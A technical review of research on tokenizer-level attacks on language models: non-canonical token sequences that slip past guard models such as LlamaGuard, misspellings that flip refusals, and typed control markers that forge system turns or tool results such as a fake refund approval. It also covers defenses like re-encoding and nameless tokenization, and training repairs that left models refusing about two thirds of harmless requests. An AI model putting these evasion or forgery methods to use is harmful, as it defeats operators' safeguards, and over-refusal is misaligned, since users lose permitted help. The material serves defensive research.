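Guard models also missed more harmful requests when the text was tokenized differently. Geh and colleagues tested LlamaGuard, which shares a tokenizer with Llama 3, and ShieldGemma, which shares one with Gemma 2. Each pair must share a tokenizer because the same token identifiers would represent different text in another vocabulary. The evasion rates below are shares of all harmful requests in each collection.

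| Guard model | Collection | Missed, canonical tokens | Missed, selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | AdvBench (520) | 3.27% | 16.15% |
| LlamaGuard | Malicious (100) | 9.00% | 16.00% |
| LlamaGuard | Masterkey (45) | 33.33% | 55.56% |
| ShieldGemma | AdvBench (520) | 53.27% | 63.27% |
| ShieldGemma | Malicious (100) | 79.00% | 86.00% |
| ShieldGemma | Masterkey (45) | 80.00% | 86.67% |

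LlamaGuard missed 17 AdvBench requests in their ordinary form and 84 under a different tokenization. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 277 to 329, but it gives little protection even against ordinary requests, since it misses more than half of the harmful ones. An operator would gain more by replacing it than by fixing its handling of tokens. Masterkey has only 45 requests, so LlamaGuard's large percentage increase there amounts to ten additional misses.

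The researchers reused the tokenizations they had selected against the chat models and didn't tailor any to the guards. That makes the test fairly realistic, because an attacker needs one tokenization that both gets past the guard and draws an answer from the target. An attacker who tailored the tokenization to the guard could probably evade it more often, but might get a less useful answer. The paper reports the guards' misses and the chat models' answers separately, so it's unclear how many of LlamaGuard's 84 misses would have led to a harmful response.

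Retokenization also leaves the visible text unchanged, so the guard models had no unusual wording to detect. In a separate check on 100 harmless questions, LlamaGuard flagged 2 percent in canonical tokens and 3 percent in selected ones. When the researchers applied attacks that add text to the same questions, it flagged between 38 and 95 percent. Geh and colleagues suspect that LlamaGuard's training included the well-known attacks that change the text, so it flags their style regardless of the question. This catches most of those attacks, but it also flags harmless questions written in the same style.

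### Why a text box stops the attack

All of these results depend on the attacker's token identifiers reaching the model unchanged. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is impossible on a closed service that doesn't accept raw tokens, because the service's own tokenizer always turns "penguin" into [p, enguin].

The attack therefore can't be used against most systems that put a guard in front of a chat model either. If the stages pass plain text to each other, the guard and the target both encode it canonically. The LlamaGuard figures apply to a service that accepts token identifiers and passes them to the guard unchanged.

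In a further experiment by Geh and colleagues, an attacker appends a malicious instruction in non-canonical tokens to another user's harmless request. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and intended output, retokenizing the instruction consistently raised the success rate. However, the attacker has to intercept the request before it reaches the model and add token identifiers to it. An attacker who hides an instruction on a web page can't choose its tokens this way, because the instruction arrives as text.

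A service that does take identifiers can get the same protection by *re-encoding* them, which means decoding them to text and then encoding the text again. If τ is encoding and κ is decoding, the service replaces each incoming sequence v with τ(κ(v)). The sequences [p, enguin] and [peng, uin] both decode to "penguin", so re-encoding turns both into [p, enguin].

#### Do duplicate tokens spoil re-encoding?

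Geh and colleagues doubt that re-encoding is a complete defense. They write that it would solve the problem if the tokenizer were bijective, meaning that texts and token sequences matched one to one, but that real tokenizers aren't. For example, Gemma 2's vocabulary has two entries for the letter q, with the identifiers 330 and 235317. Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such conflicting pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

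But the duplicates don't defeat the defense. If an attacker sends the one of the two q tokens that the tokenizer would not have used, decoding turns it into the letter q, and encoding turns that letter into the token the tokenizer always uses in that place. The result τ(κ(v)) depends only on the text κ(v), so any two sequences that spell the same text become the same sequence.

The defense only needs the encoder to always produce the same tokens for the same text, which standard BPE does. A one-to-one match between texts and token sequences can't be the right requirement, because non-canonical tokenizations then wouldn't exist and there would be nothing to defend against.

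Duplicates cause a loss of information because, after re-encoding, nobody can tell which q the sender used. That would matter to an honest program that relied on the difference, but when the sender is an attacker, the purpose of re-encoding is to remove that information.

The counts may also overstate how widespread duplication is, because they count pairs. A group of k tokens that decode to the same string forms k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so one group of 130 tokens would give 8,385. Fragments of multi-byte characters may form such groups, since a lone fragment usually decodes to a placeholder symbol. Re-encoding a text that breaks off in the middle of such a character does change the text, but this happens at the edge and gives an attacker no control over how the rest is split into tokens.

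Re-encoding has no effect on changes to the text itself, such as misspellings, and it can't protect an open model on an attacker's own computer, where the attacker can skip that step. It also has to treat text that spells out a control token as ordinary text, which takes separate precautions.

#### What re-encoding costs

Many chat services already re-encode text, often without safety in mind. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for models that work through long tasks with tools. At every turn, the client sends the whole conversation back as structured text, and the server rebuilds the prompt and encodes it again. The model may then receive its own earlier words as different tokens from the ones it generated.

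That usually changes a few tokens, but rebuilding the prompt can change more. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* reports tests on a small set of constructed cases. Reapplying the chat template left the text unchanged in only two of six cases, and writing out a tool call again changed it in all nine. The cases were built to find problems, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but they suggest that reassembling the conversation causes more of the disruption than encoding it does.

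Developers who want to avoid such changes can use a token-in/token-out interface, which feeds the model's original token identifiers back to it. This is safe if the server stores the identifiers. If the client stores them and sends them back, an outsider can substitute different ones and so choose the tokenization directly, which a text box does not allow.

Rejecting non-canonical input would be stricter than re-encoding it. The server would compare v with τ(κ(v)) and refuse the request if they differ. This takes one decoding and one encoding, which is fast. *Look It Up* runs a similar round-trip check after every generated token, and its checks add 0.70 milliseconds per token. But if about a third of Llama 2's 200-token texts change when re-encoded, the server would wrongly reject about a third of them when an honest client sent them back. Silently re-encoding them does much less harm.

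Blocking token identifiers also has a drawback for legitimate users, who may need them for fine-tuning and computing embeddings, according to Geh and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues found that a different tokenization can also improve results. Llama-3.1-8B normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits counted from the left. Grouping the digits from the right, as people do with thousands separators, raised its accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. An operator could still fix this grouping on the server without letting customers choose their own tokens.

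A model can also produce a non-canonical tokenization within a single reply, where it is harder to see from outside and isn't re-encoded until the reply is finished. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes a resulting error in a word-replacement task, in which the model replaces a word's token identifiers with new ones that spell the same word, leaving the text unchanged. This isn't an attack, but it shows that non-canonical tokens can enter the model's context even in a text-only service.

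### Training on random tokenizations

Another remedy is to change the model so that it behaves the same under any tokenization of the text. Steger and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on *Language Game*, a set of multiple-choice questions about the letters in words. After ordinary training on canonical tokens, the model answered 94.0 percent of the questions correctly in canonical form, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 percentage points when the questions were tokenized randomly.

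Training on random tokenizations removed most of that loss. With the simplest method, StochasTok, one additional cut for every ten canonical tokens reduced the loss to 11.7 points, and one for every two reduced it to 0.5. Accuracy on canonical tokens stayed at 94.8 percent in both cases, and the model takes no more compute to run afterward.

StochasTok repeatedly splits a token into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary, so it can never produce some tokenizations. Steger and colleagues give the example of "revolution", which has the valid tokenization [re, vol, ution]. StochasTok would need two splits to reach it, with either "revol" or "volution" as an intermediate token, but neither is in the vocabulary. They therefore designed Uniform-K, which gives every tokenization at a chosen distance the same chance of being selected and can also cut across the canonical boundaries. For example,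 it could turn [p, enguin] into [peng, uin], which splitting alone cannot do.

The difference matters most against an attacker. When the researchers selected tokenizations that would make the model answer wrongly, the canonically trained model's accuracy fell from 94 to 6.1 percent. The model trained with Uniform-K lost about a quarter of its correct answers, but still got 69.6 percent right. A model that holds up fairly well under random tokenizations can therefore still fail badly when an attacker chooses them.

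Other ways of exposing a model to random tokenizations helped less. Steger and colleagues pretrained a very small model, with 50 million weights, on random tokenizations. This raised its accuracy but made it only mildly robust until they also used random tokenizations in fine-tuning. They also put ten solved examples in random tokenizations into the prompt of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, without any training. This raised accuracy on randomly tokenized *Language Game* questions from 70.3 to about 81 percent, but the gains on six general benchmarks were usually only a few points.

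Their paper also contains a mathematical bound on how much a simplified, one-layer model's output can change. The bound has the form

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d − 1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

where ‖W‖ measures the size of the embedding weights, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, C₁C₂ reflects how sensitive the rest of the layer is, and k is the greatest distance the attacker may move. Allowing four times the distance doubles the bound. Steger and colleagues take this as support for random tokenization in training, but the formula has no term for how the model was trained. Training can lower the bound only by changing the weights. They do find that related tokenizations have more similar embeddings after random training, which fits that account without proving it.

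Ghosh and Jyothi got a less encouraging result with a similar method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, with up to 30 tokenizations of each, and then tested it in all their languages. In the best case, accuracy rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent on randomly tokenized questions and from 78.3 to 81.8 percent on canonical ones, so the relative loss from unusual tokens barely changed, from 8.5 to 8.6 percent. The method made the model better at the task but not noticeably less sensitive to tokenization, although they call it an effective mitigation. Fine-tuning on the same questions repeated 30 times in canonical tokens gave a relative loss of 9.4 percent, so at most the varied tokenizations prevented a slight worsening.

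Differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Steger and colleagues used about 10,000 training questions and tested the model on the same kind of puzzle, which is entirely about how words are spelled. Their canonically trained model also had much more accuracy to lose. Qwen3 was already fairly robust on general knowledge, so the training had less room to improve it.

Neither study trained or tested refusals. Steger and colleagues limited their work to question answering, where the goal is a correct answer under every tokenization. A model should also refuse harmful requests however they are tokenized, and one that only learns to read unusual tokenizations better might become easier to exploit. The obvious experiment would be to train the model on safety examples in random tokenizations, then measure how often it refuses retokenized harmful requests and how often it wrongly refuses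 harmless ones.

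## Small spelling changes and a model's refusals

An attacker who can only type can't control how a service splits text, but can write text that it will split into unfamiliar pieces. The toy merge list from the first section encodes "lower" as one token. If someone swaps two letters and types "lwoer", only the merge e+r still applies, and the result is [l, w, o, er]. Most readers would take this for a typo, but the model receives four identifiers, none of them the one it learned for "lower". A stray space has a similar effect. The tokenizer splits at spaces before it merges, so "lo wer" becomes [lo] and [w, er].

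Anyone who can send a message can cause this, and re-encoding doesn't help, because [l, w, o, er] is the canonical tokenization of "lwoer".

### The first word of a refusal

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, where stock phrases such as "I cannot" appear. Even a model without safety training gave fewer harmful answers when the researchers started its reply with such a phrase. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) calls these tokens "safety trigger tokens".

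*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a reason why refusal training mainly changes the opening of a refusal. Developers train the model on whole refusals, but once "I cannot" is in place, the rest is easy to predict, so the model learns little from the later tokens.

Li and colleagues connect this weakness to the tokenizer. In their account, a spelling change breaks up a word that marks the request as harmful, and the model's last layers of processing then produce a weaker preference for opening with a refusal. If the preference gets weak enough, the model opens with a compliant word instead and may go on to write something harmful.

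They measure the preference with the *logit gap*. Before a model picks a token, it gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The gap compares two kinds of opening at the first position of the reply:

gap = z(refusal) − z(compliance)

Here z(refusal) is the logit for opening with a refusal, and z(compliance) is the logit for opening with agreement, such as "Sure". If these are 12 and 9 for a hypothetical request, the gap is 3. Since probabilities grow exponentially with logits, the refusal is e³, or about 20, times as likely as the agreement. If a misspelling lowers z(refusal) to 8.5 and leaves z(compliance) at 9, the gap becomes −0.5, and the refusal is only about 0.6 times as likely as the agreement.

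The gap predicts refusals well on some models and poorly on others. Li and colleagues tested this on 400 replies from four models by calculating how often a refused request had a larger gap than an answered one, where guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen3-4B and 0.80 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B. A reply can also begin with neither a refusal nor an agreement, as in two of their printed examples, where the model starts by suggesting that the message contains a typo.

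Most single-letter changes barely move the gap. Li and colleagues tried more than half a million on four models, with about 50 harmful requests per model. Every change altered the tokens, but only 13 to 25 percent, depending on the model, moved the gap by more than 1. Where Li and colleagues report a model's average gap, it is roughly 9 to 16, so an ordinary typo will rarely undo a refusal.

### From a flipped word to a harmful answer

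In the main experiment, Li and colleagues selected altered requests that weakened the refusal, so the results apply to deliberate attacks. They tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion weights (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. When a model had refused a request in its original spelling, the altered version turned the gap negative in 80 to 100 percent of cases. A similar test on 50 requests, which served as the baseline for their repair experiments, gave lower figures for three of the models: 65.3 percent for Llama, 68.8 percent for Qwen2.5 and 78.7 percent for Qwen3.

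Far fewer of these flips produced a harmful answer. The 48 percent mentioned earlier includes partly harmful answers and covers four of the five models.

| Model | Flips with an at least partly harmful reply | Of these, fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 46 (65%) | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 39 (56%) | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16 of 41 (39%) | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12 of 41 (29%) | 3 |
| All four | 80 of 167 (48%) | 30 |

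Only 30 of the 167 replies, or 18 percent, fully met the harmful request. The abstract calls all 80 "genuinely harmful", but the instructions for rating a reply as partly harmful mention "significant caveats".

The ratings are uncertain. A language model, Gemini Flash 2.5, produced them, and nobody compared them with human ratings. Li and colleagues had three models rate a separate set of 200 replies, all from versions of Llama-3.1-8B. On average, pairs of raters agreed on 79 percent of the replies, and their estimates of the attack's success rate against the same version differed by up to 18 percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into differences of less than ten points.

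### Where in the network the signal weakens

To find out where the preference for refusing gets lost, Li and colleagues used *activation patching*. They ran a request through the model in its original spelling and saved the numbers each layer produced at the last position, from which the model predicts its first word. They then ran the altered request and replaced that position's numbers with the saved ones, one layer at a time. The share of the lost gap that comes back is

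restoration = (gap with patch − gap altered) / (gap original − gap altered)

In the invented example, a patch that raises the gap from −0.5 to 2.3 restores 2.8 of the lost 3.5 points, or 80 percent.

Li and colleagues conclude that the disruption lies in roughly the last 30 percent of layers, but the layers they list match this only loosely. For Llama-3.1-8B, they list layers 16 to 31 of 32, the whole second half of the network, and for Mistral nearly the same range. Each estimate is based on 20 prompts and has a margin of error of 15 to 21 percentage points.

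Some figures in the appendix also conflict with the method as described. Patching the last position near the end of the network should close nearly the whole gap, because little processing remains to undo the patch. But for a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the reported figure is over 100 percent at the first layer and about 1 percent at layer 31. That pattern would make sense if the researchers had patched the altered words instead, since repairing those helps only before later layers have used them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a disruption occurs somewhere in the network than that it occurs at a precise location.

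The models don't seem to have simply overlooked the misspelled words. Li and colleagues measured the late layers' attention to the key words (attention is the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens). After the spelling change, attention fell by 11 to 29 percent on the Qwen and Gemma models but rose by 9 percent on Llama and 18 percent on Mistral. The gap collapsed on all five models, including the two where attention rose.

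Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, reach a similar account with a different method. They mixed English with Hindi in Latin letters and spelled key words by sound, in the way that people sometimes text "dezain" for "design". They then trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of Llama-3-8B to tell harmful English requests from harmless ones. At layers 7 to 17, the classifier also worked almost perfectly on the misspelled requests, but from layer 24 on it did no better than guessing. The information needed to recognize a harmful request apparently survives the misspelling for about half the network and then stops being usable in the same form. (The harmless requests came from a different collection, so the classifier may partly have recognized the kind of question instead of the harm.)

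Aswal and Jaiswal then retrained only the layers after 17, so that the model would respond to a misspelled request as it did to the English version. This reduced the share of successful attacks from 46 to 22 percent on 521 automatically generated requests. The result makes it more plausible that the later layers are involved, although nearly half of the successful attacks remained. The study is weaker evidence about spelling itself, because adding misspellings to the mixture of languages increased successful attacks in only two of the four text models. Every misspelled request also contained Hindi, so no test isolates the effect of the spelling.

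#### The label on Llama's tokenizer

Li and colleagues group their models by whether the disruption is concentrated in a few layers, as in Qwen and Gemma, or spread over many, as in Llama and Mistral. They note that the type of tokenizer varies with this pattern, but they mislabel Llama 3.1's tokenizer as SentencePiece, a Google tokenizing library. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the vocabulary combines 100,000 tokens from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer, with 28,000 more for languages other than English. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) found that the tokenizer's merge list extends GPT-3.5's. Hugging Face's *Tiktoken and interaction with Transformers* also lists Llama 3 among the models released with a tiktoken file.

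Gemma 3 does use a SentencePiece tokenizer, according to Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). With the labels corrected, the concentrated group includes a SentencePiece model and the distributed group includes a tiktoken model, so the tokenizer's label doesn't explain the pattern. Li and colleagues had cautioned that five models are too few to establish a pattern. The mistake doesn't affect their main argument, because Llama 3.1 uses BPE and breaks up misspelled words under either label.

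### What the controls rule out

A spelling change breaks up the words in a request and also makes it look odd, and the oddness alone might confuse the model. Li and colleagues separated the two effects using the Unicode changes mentioned earlier, which leave the key words whole. The eight kinds they tried moved the gap by 0.48 on average, against 1.07 for inserted spaces, so oddness without broken words had almost half the effect. They ran this comparison only on Qwen3-4B.

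Li and colleagues tested whether breaking up any word is enough to avoid a refusal. They altered a single word in each request to six models, choosing either a word tied to the harm or a neutral one. They allowed up to 200 altered versions per request and counted a success if any version drew a reply without refusal wording.

| Model | Success, harm-related word altered | Success, neutral word altered |
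|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9% | 13.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.3% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.4% | 12.1% |

Altering the harm-related word rather than a neutral one raised the success rate on every model by 16 to 28 percentage points, and tripled it on Llama, so the choice of word clearly matters. But on Gemma and Mistral, altering a neutral word still worked for well over half of the requests, which the account doesn't explain well. These models' refusals may have been so unstable that almost any small change could overturn them, given 200 tries. With only one altered version per request, the rates were 5 to 18 percent for harm-related words and 1 to 11 percent for neutral ones. The rates would also be lower if the test had counted only harmful answers, because it counted any reply without refusal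 wording as a success, including confused ones.

The last control tests whether the preference for refusing comes from pretraining or from later training. If it were already present after pretraining, a lack of misspelled examples in safety training could hardly explain its weakness. Li and colleagues compared three models with their pretrained-only versions and found average gaps of 1.6 to 2.6 before the later training and 9.0 to 15.7 after it. Most of the preference therefore comes from the later training. But that training also teaches the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so safety examples may not account for the whole increase.

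### The missing examples

Li and colleagues explain the weakness much as Geh and colleagues explain theirs. They say pretraining teaches a model to read misspellings to some degree, but safety training doesn't teach it to refuse misspelled requests. The direct evidence for the claim about safety training is their scan of 30,000 public training examples, which found no deliberately broken-up prompts.

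They tested the detectors on sentences they had altered themselves. The detectors found every sentence with digits in place of letters or with many inserted spaces, and 99 percent of those with scrambled capitals, but only 30 percent of those with a few inserted spaces. If the scanned examples are typical, finding none in 30,000 means that the easily detected kinds probably make up less than one in 10,000. Lightly broken-up prompts could be more common, since the detectors miss most of them. Li and colleagues reply that such light changes don't cause the collapse they measured.

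The larger uncertainty is whether these datasets resemble what the developers used. None of the companies behind the five models made its full safety training data available for this scan, and a company that trained on misspelled requests might well keep those examples private. The models' behavior is consistent with such examples being rare or ineffective, but isn't enough to determine which.

### Attempts to repair the refusals

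If missing examples are the cause, adding them should help. Li and colleagues tried this in 68 configurations, 55 of which were separately trained models. Their experiment is close to the one that the studies of random tokenizations left out, except that here the text itself changes.

They compared two methods. In *preference training*, the model sees a good and a bad answer to the same request and learns to favor the good one. In *supervised training*, it learns to reproduce a given answer, here a refusal written by GPT-4o. Both methods adjusted only a small set of added weights. The table shows the results of training on 1,000 examples. Half were ordinary helpful exchanges, and the other half were harmful requests in altered spelling. "Attack" is the share of 200 harmful requests for which an altered version got a harmful or partly harmful answer. "Over-refusal" is the share of 250 harmless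 requests that the model refused. These requests only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Model | Attack: before | Attack: preference | Attack: supervised | Over-refusal: before | Over-refusal: preference | Over-refusal: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 35.5% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 30.4% |
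| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 18.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 66.8% |

Preference training did not change over-refusal, but it hardly helped against the attack. The only promising result was a drop of seven points on Mistral. When Li and colleagues repeated that training four times on a smaller set of examples, changing only the random numbers each run started from, the attack succeeded on 37, 25, 22 and 20 percent of requests. The average of 26 percent is better than the original 35, but a developer who trains the model once could get no improvement. Six further runs on Llama with more examples gave rates from 35 to 42 percent, compared with 37 originally.

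Supervised training had a much larger effect, but most of it was unwanted. Li and colleagues say that it closed the gap in attacks on Llama, Gemma and Mistral, three of the five families. On Mistral, however, the success rate fell by only 4.5 points, well within the disagreement among the raters. The reductions on Llama and Gemma were large, but these models also refused two thirds of the harmless requests, which would make them of little use at a help desk.

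Li and colleagues also altered the spelling of harmless requests that the models wrongly refused, to test whether the models had learned to recognize misspelled harmful requests or had only become more inclined to refuse. A targeted repair should make refusals of harmful requests hard to overturn but leave mistaken refusals as easy to overturn as before. On Mistral, the share of refusals that altered spelling could overturn fell from 94 to 22 percent for harmful requests, but also from 95.5 to 4 percent for harmless ones. Gemma showed much the same pattern. Only Qwen3's results hinted at a targeted repair, with a drop of 24 points for harmful requests and none for harmless ones, though its attack rate was already low before the repair.

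The altered spellings in the training examples may not have caused the change. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on the same number of examples in normal spelling, it refused 67.6 percent of harmless requests, and its refusals became almost as hard to overturn as they had with altered spellings. Training on many refusals seems to have been enough. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on misspelled requests, as long as the training also includes misspelled harmless requests for the model to answer. Li and colleagues also leave open whether training more of the model's weights would work better.

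*ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a similar side effect without any training. In one comparison, software forced Llama-3.1-8B to start every answer with a sentence of refusal and then let it continue. A rating model judged 99 percent of the answers to harmful requests from the AdvBench collection to be safe, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 10 to 29 percent on one test set and from 11 to 23.7 percent on another. Strengthening the opening words makes a model more cautious with harmless requests as well as harmful ones, unless something else helps it tell them apart.

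A separate classifier worked better in the tests by Li and colleagues. They used Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to check the altered requests before they reached two of the models. The attack's success rate fell from 37 to 10 percent on Llama and from 35 to 7 percent on Mistral, while over-refusal rose by only 0.8 percentage points on each. However, the researchers had selected the altered requests to mislead the chat models, and an attacker can also choose spellings that mislead a guard.

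### Larger models and models that reason

The one-word test included Qwen2.5-72B, which has about ten times as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B. Altering a harm-related word succeeded on 30.4 percent of requests with the larger model and 47 percent with the smaller one. Li and colleagues do not think one large model is enough to establish a trend.

Letting the model reason before it answers may matter more than size. With reasoning switched on, the attack's successes on Qwen3-4B fell from 11 of 200 requests (5.5 percent) to 3 (1.5 percent). In nearly all of its refusals, the model had first spelled the altered words correctly in its reasoning and recognized the danger. Spelling a word correctly restores its familiar tokens before the model chooses the first word of its answer. The result fits the account well, but the difference is small. Asking for an analysis of the request first had mixed results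 in models not trained to reason. Mistral's refusals rose from 36 to 62 percent of 50 altered requests, while Llama's fell from 70 to 64 percent.

Aswal and Jaiswal write that the weakness persists in state-of-the-art models including Gemini-3-Pro, but they tested that model only on generating images. A brief search found no published test of misspelled text requests on the frontier models of 2026. The closest paper it found was *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers ciphers instead of misspellings and recommends forcing models to reason before they answer.

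## Text that imitates a model's control tokens

A misspelling gives a model unfamiliar tokens for a familiar word. An attacker can also type ordinary characters that the tokenizer turns into a control token, which should come only from the service's own software.

Suppose a chat template opens the operator's instructions with the invented marker @@system@@, whose identifier is 9001, and uses similar markers for the user, tool results and the end of a turn. The template joins the conversation into one text. Before splitting that text into words, the tokenizer replaces each marker with its identifier. If a customer types @@system@@ in a message, the tokenizer replaces that too, and the model receives 9001 twice. The sequence doesn't show which one came from the operator's software and which from the customer, so the text after the customer's marker looks like the operator's instructions. An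 attacker can also type markers to end the user's turn early and start a new one, or to fake a tool result, such as the approval of a refund.

A safer tokenizer would convert the typed marker into ordinary tokens, perhaps [@@, system, @@], and reserve token 9001 for the template. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that both versions decode to the same text, so they look the same in the service's logs. An open model's markers can't be kept secret, because its template is public.

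### The comparison with databases

Databases once had a similar problem. A website might look up orders by taking the name a visitor types and pasting it into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor could type a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then add a command of their own. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of flaw back to payphones, which signaled that a caller had hung up by sending a tone down the same line as the voice. Anyone who could whistle that tone could make free calls. Prepared statements fixed the problem for databases by having the program send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

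Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that tokenizers create a weakness equivalent to SQL injection when they recognize special tokens in input text. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous. A language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the prepared statements that prevent SQL injection.

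Both views can be right, because a tokenizer can follow an absolute rule about which token IDs a message may produce, while the model has only learned tendencies in how it responds to those IDs.

### The audit of 256 tokenizers

Hugging Face's library has a setting, `split_special_tokens`, that makes the tokenizer split markers like ordinary text. Willison mentions it as a remedy but prefers the library's function for filling in chat templates, which he says "should correctly handle this", though he asks for confirmation. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published an audit showing that the function usually doesn't handle markers correctly.

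The study started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, then excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would load only by running the publisher's own code. For each of the remaining 256, it determined which control identifiers the template produces and tried to produce the same ones from a user message. This worked on every tokenizer, and on 99.6 percent of them it also worked through the template function. With the setting switched on, the forgery still worked on 145 tokenizers (56.6 percent).

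The setting misses markers because it covers only tokens that the publisher has flagged as "special". Publishers often don't flag the markers around tool calls, tool results and a model's reasoning, so the tokenizer still converts them. A likely reason for omitting the flag is that the library hides special tokens when it decodes a reply, and agent software (which lets a model use tools) needs to find the tool calls in that reply. The setting therefore often fails to protect the part of the conversation where the model receives text from web pages, emails and databases.

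| Developer | Tokenizers tested | Forgeable with the setting on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 50.0% |
| Allen Institute for AI | 4 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0% |
| Google | 5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0% |
| Others | 132 | 50.8% |

Qwen accounts for 50 of the 145 failures, and several of the other percentages are based on only a few tokenizers. Popular tokenizers may also be counted many times, because developers reuse them. Zhan and colleagues therefore grouped the 400 most downloaded chat models into 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. The problem was common even with each configuration counted once, since the setting missed tool or reasoning markers in 33 of the 67. Those 33 configurations cover 255 of the 400 models.

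Both audits concern open models that people run on their own servers. Zhan and colleagues confirmed that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, converted all six markers they tried in both user messages and tool results. A hosted service can reject any message that contains a marker, and outsiders can't inspect its tokenizer.

### How nameless tokenization works

Nameless tokenization, the defense that Yang and colleagues propose, gives the template and the messages separate routes to the model. Control tokens keep their identifiers but no longer have a spelling, or "name", that any message could use. The method works in four steps:

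1. The software copies the tokenizer and empties the table that links markers to their identifiers. It also removes a step that adds markers at the start or end of a text. The copy splits ordinary words as before, but treats @@system@@ as ordinary characters.
2. It fills in the chat template with a placeholder where each message would go. Any marker in the result must come from the template, since no outside text is present yet.
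3. It cuts the result at those markers and writes their identifiers directly into the sequence, so the template's @@system@@ becomes 9001.
4. It puts the messages back in place of the placeholders and runs everything between the markers through the altered copy, in the longest possible stretches. The splits at the edges of a message therefore stay the same as in normal use.

If E is the altered copy and C is the set of control identifiers that the template uses, the guarantee is

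E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

No message can produce any of those control identifiers, however its author spells it. Yang and colleagues also tried 16,415 variations of real markers. With a standard tokenizer, 27.3 percent produced a control identifier. The library's setting reduced this to 5.1 percent. Nameless tokenization reduced it to zero, and it also passes every character of the message to the model unchanged.

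The guarantee depends on the emptied table being the only possible source of the control identifiers. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that five tool markers in Kimi-K2, an open model, are in the base vocabulary, where ordinary merging might still produce them. For such tokenizers, they use a version of the encoder that excludes those identifiers and splits the text another way. They also warn against skipping the marker search by calling the BPE step on its own. This appears to work on plain English markers, but it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji.

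The defense has almost no effect on ordinary text. In Yang's tests, every prompt without an attack produced the same tokens as before, and average accuracy was 88.9 percent with the defense and 89.1 percent without it. Zhan's encoder changed no tokens in 545 harmless tool results.

The guarantee doesn't cover services that accept token identifiers from outsiders, or how a model responds to text that merely looks like a marker.

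### A marker's appearance and its identifier

Yang and colleagues gave five open models 296 short tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was positive. They added an instruction to each text to output a meaningless code, and counted the attack as successful if the code appeared in the reply.

A forged user turn makes it look as if the model has already answered and the user now wants something else. The defense lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.9 to 92.8 percent, and nearly all of that drop came from one model, Ministral-3-8B. Even misspelled markers, which never become control tokens, succeeded 93.0 percent of the time. With a differently worded instruction, the identifiers gave the attacker no advantage on average.

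Identifiers mattered more for forged tool results, where the attack's average success rate across two models fell from 33.1 to 7.4 percent. The drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, where the rate fell from 66.2 to 14.5 percent, because the attack never worked on Ministral.

Forged system turns became *more* successful, rising from 46.9 to 68.0 percent on average:

| Model | No marker | Forged system turn, standard tokenizer | Forged system turn, nameless |
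|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.1% | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 25.7% | 90.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 100% | 71.3% |
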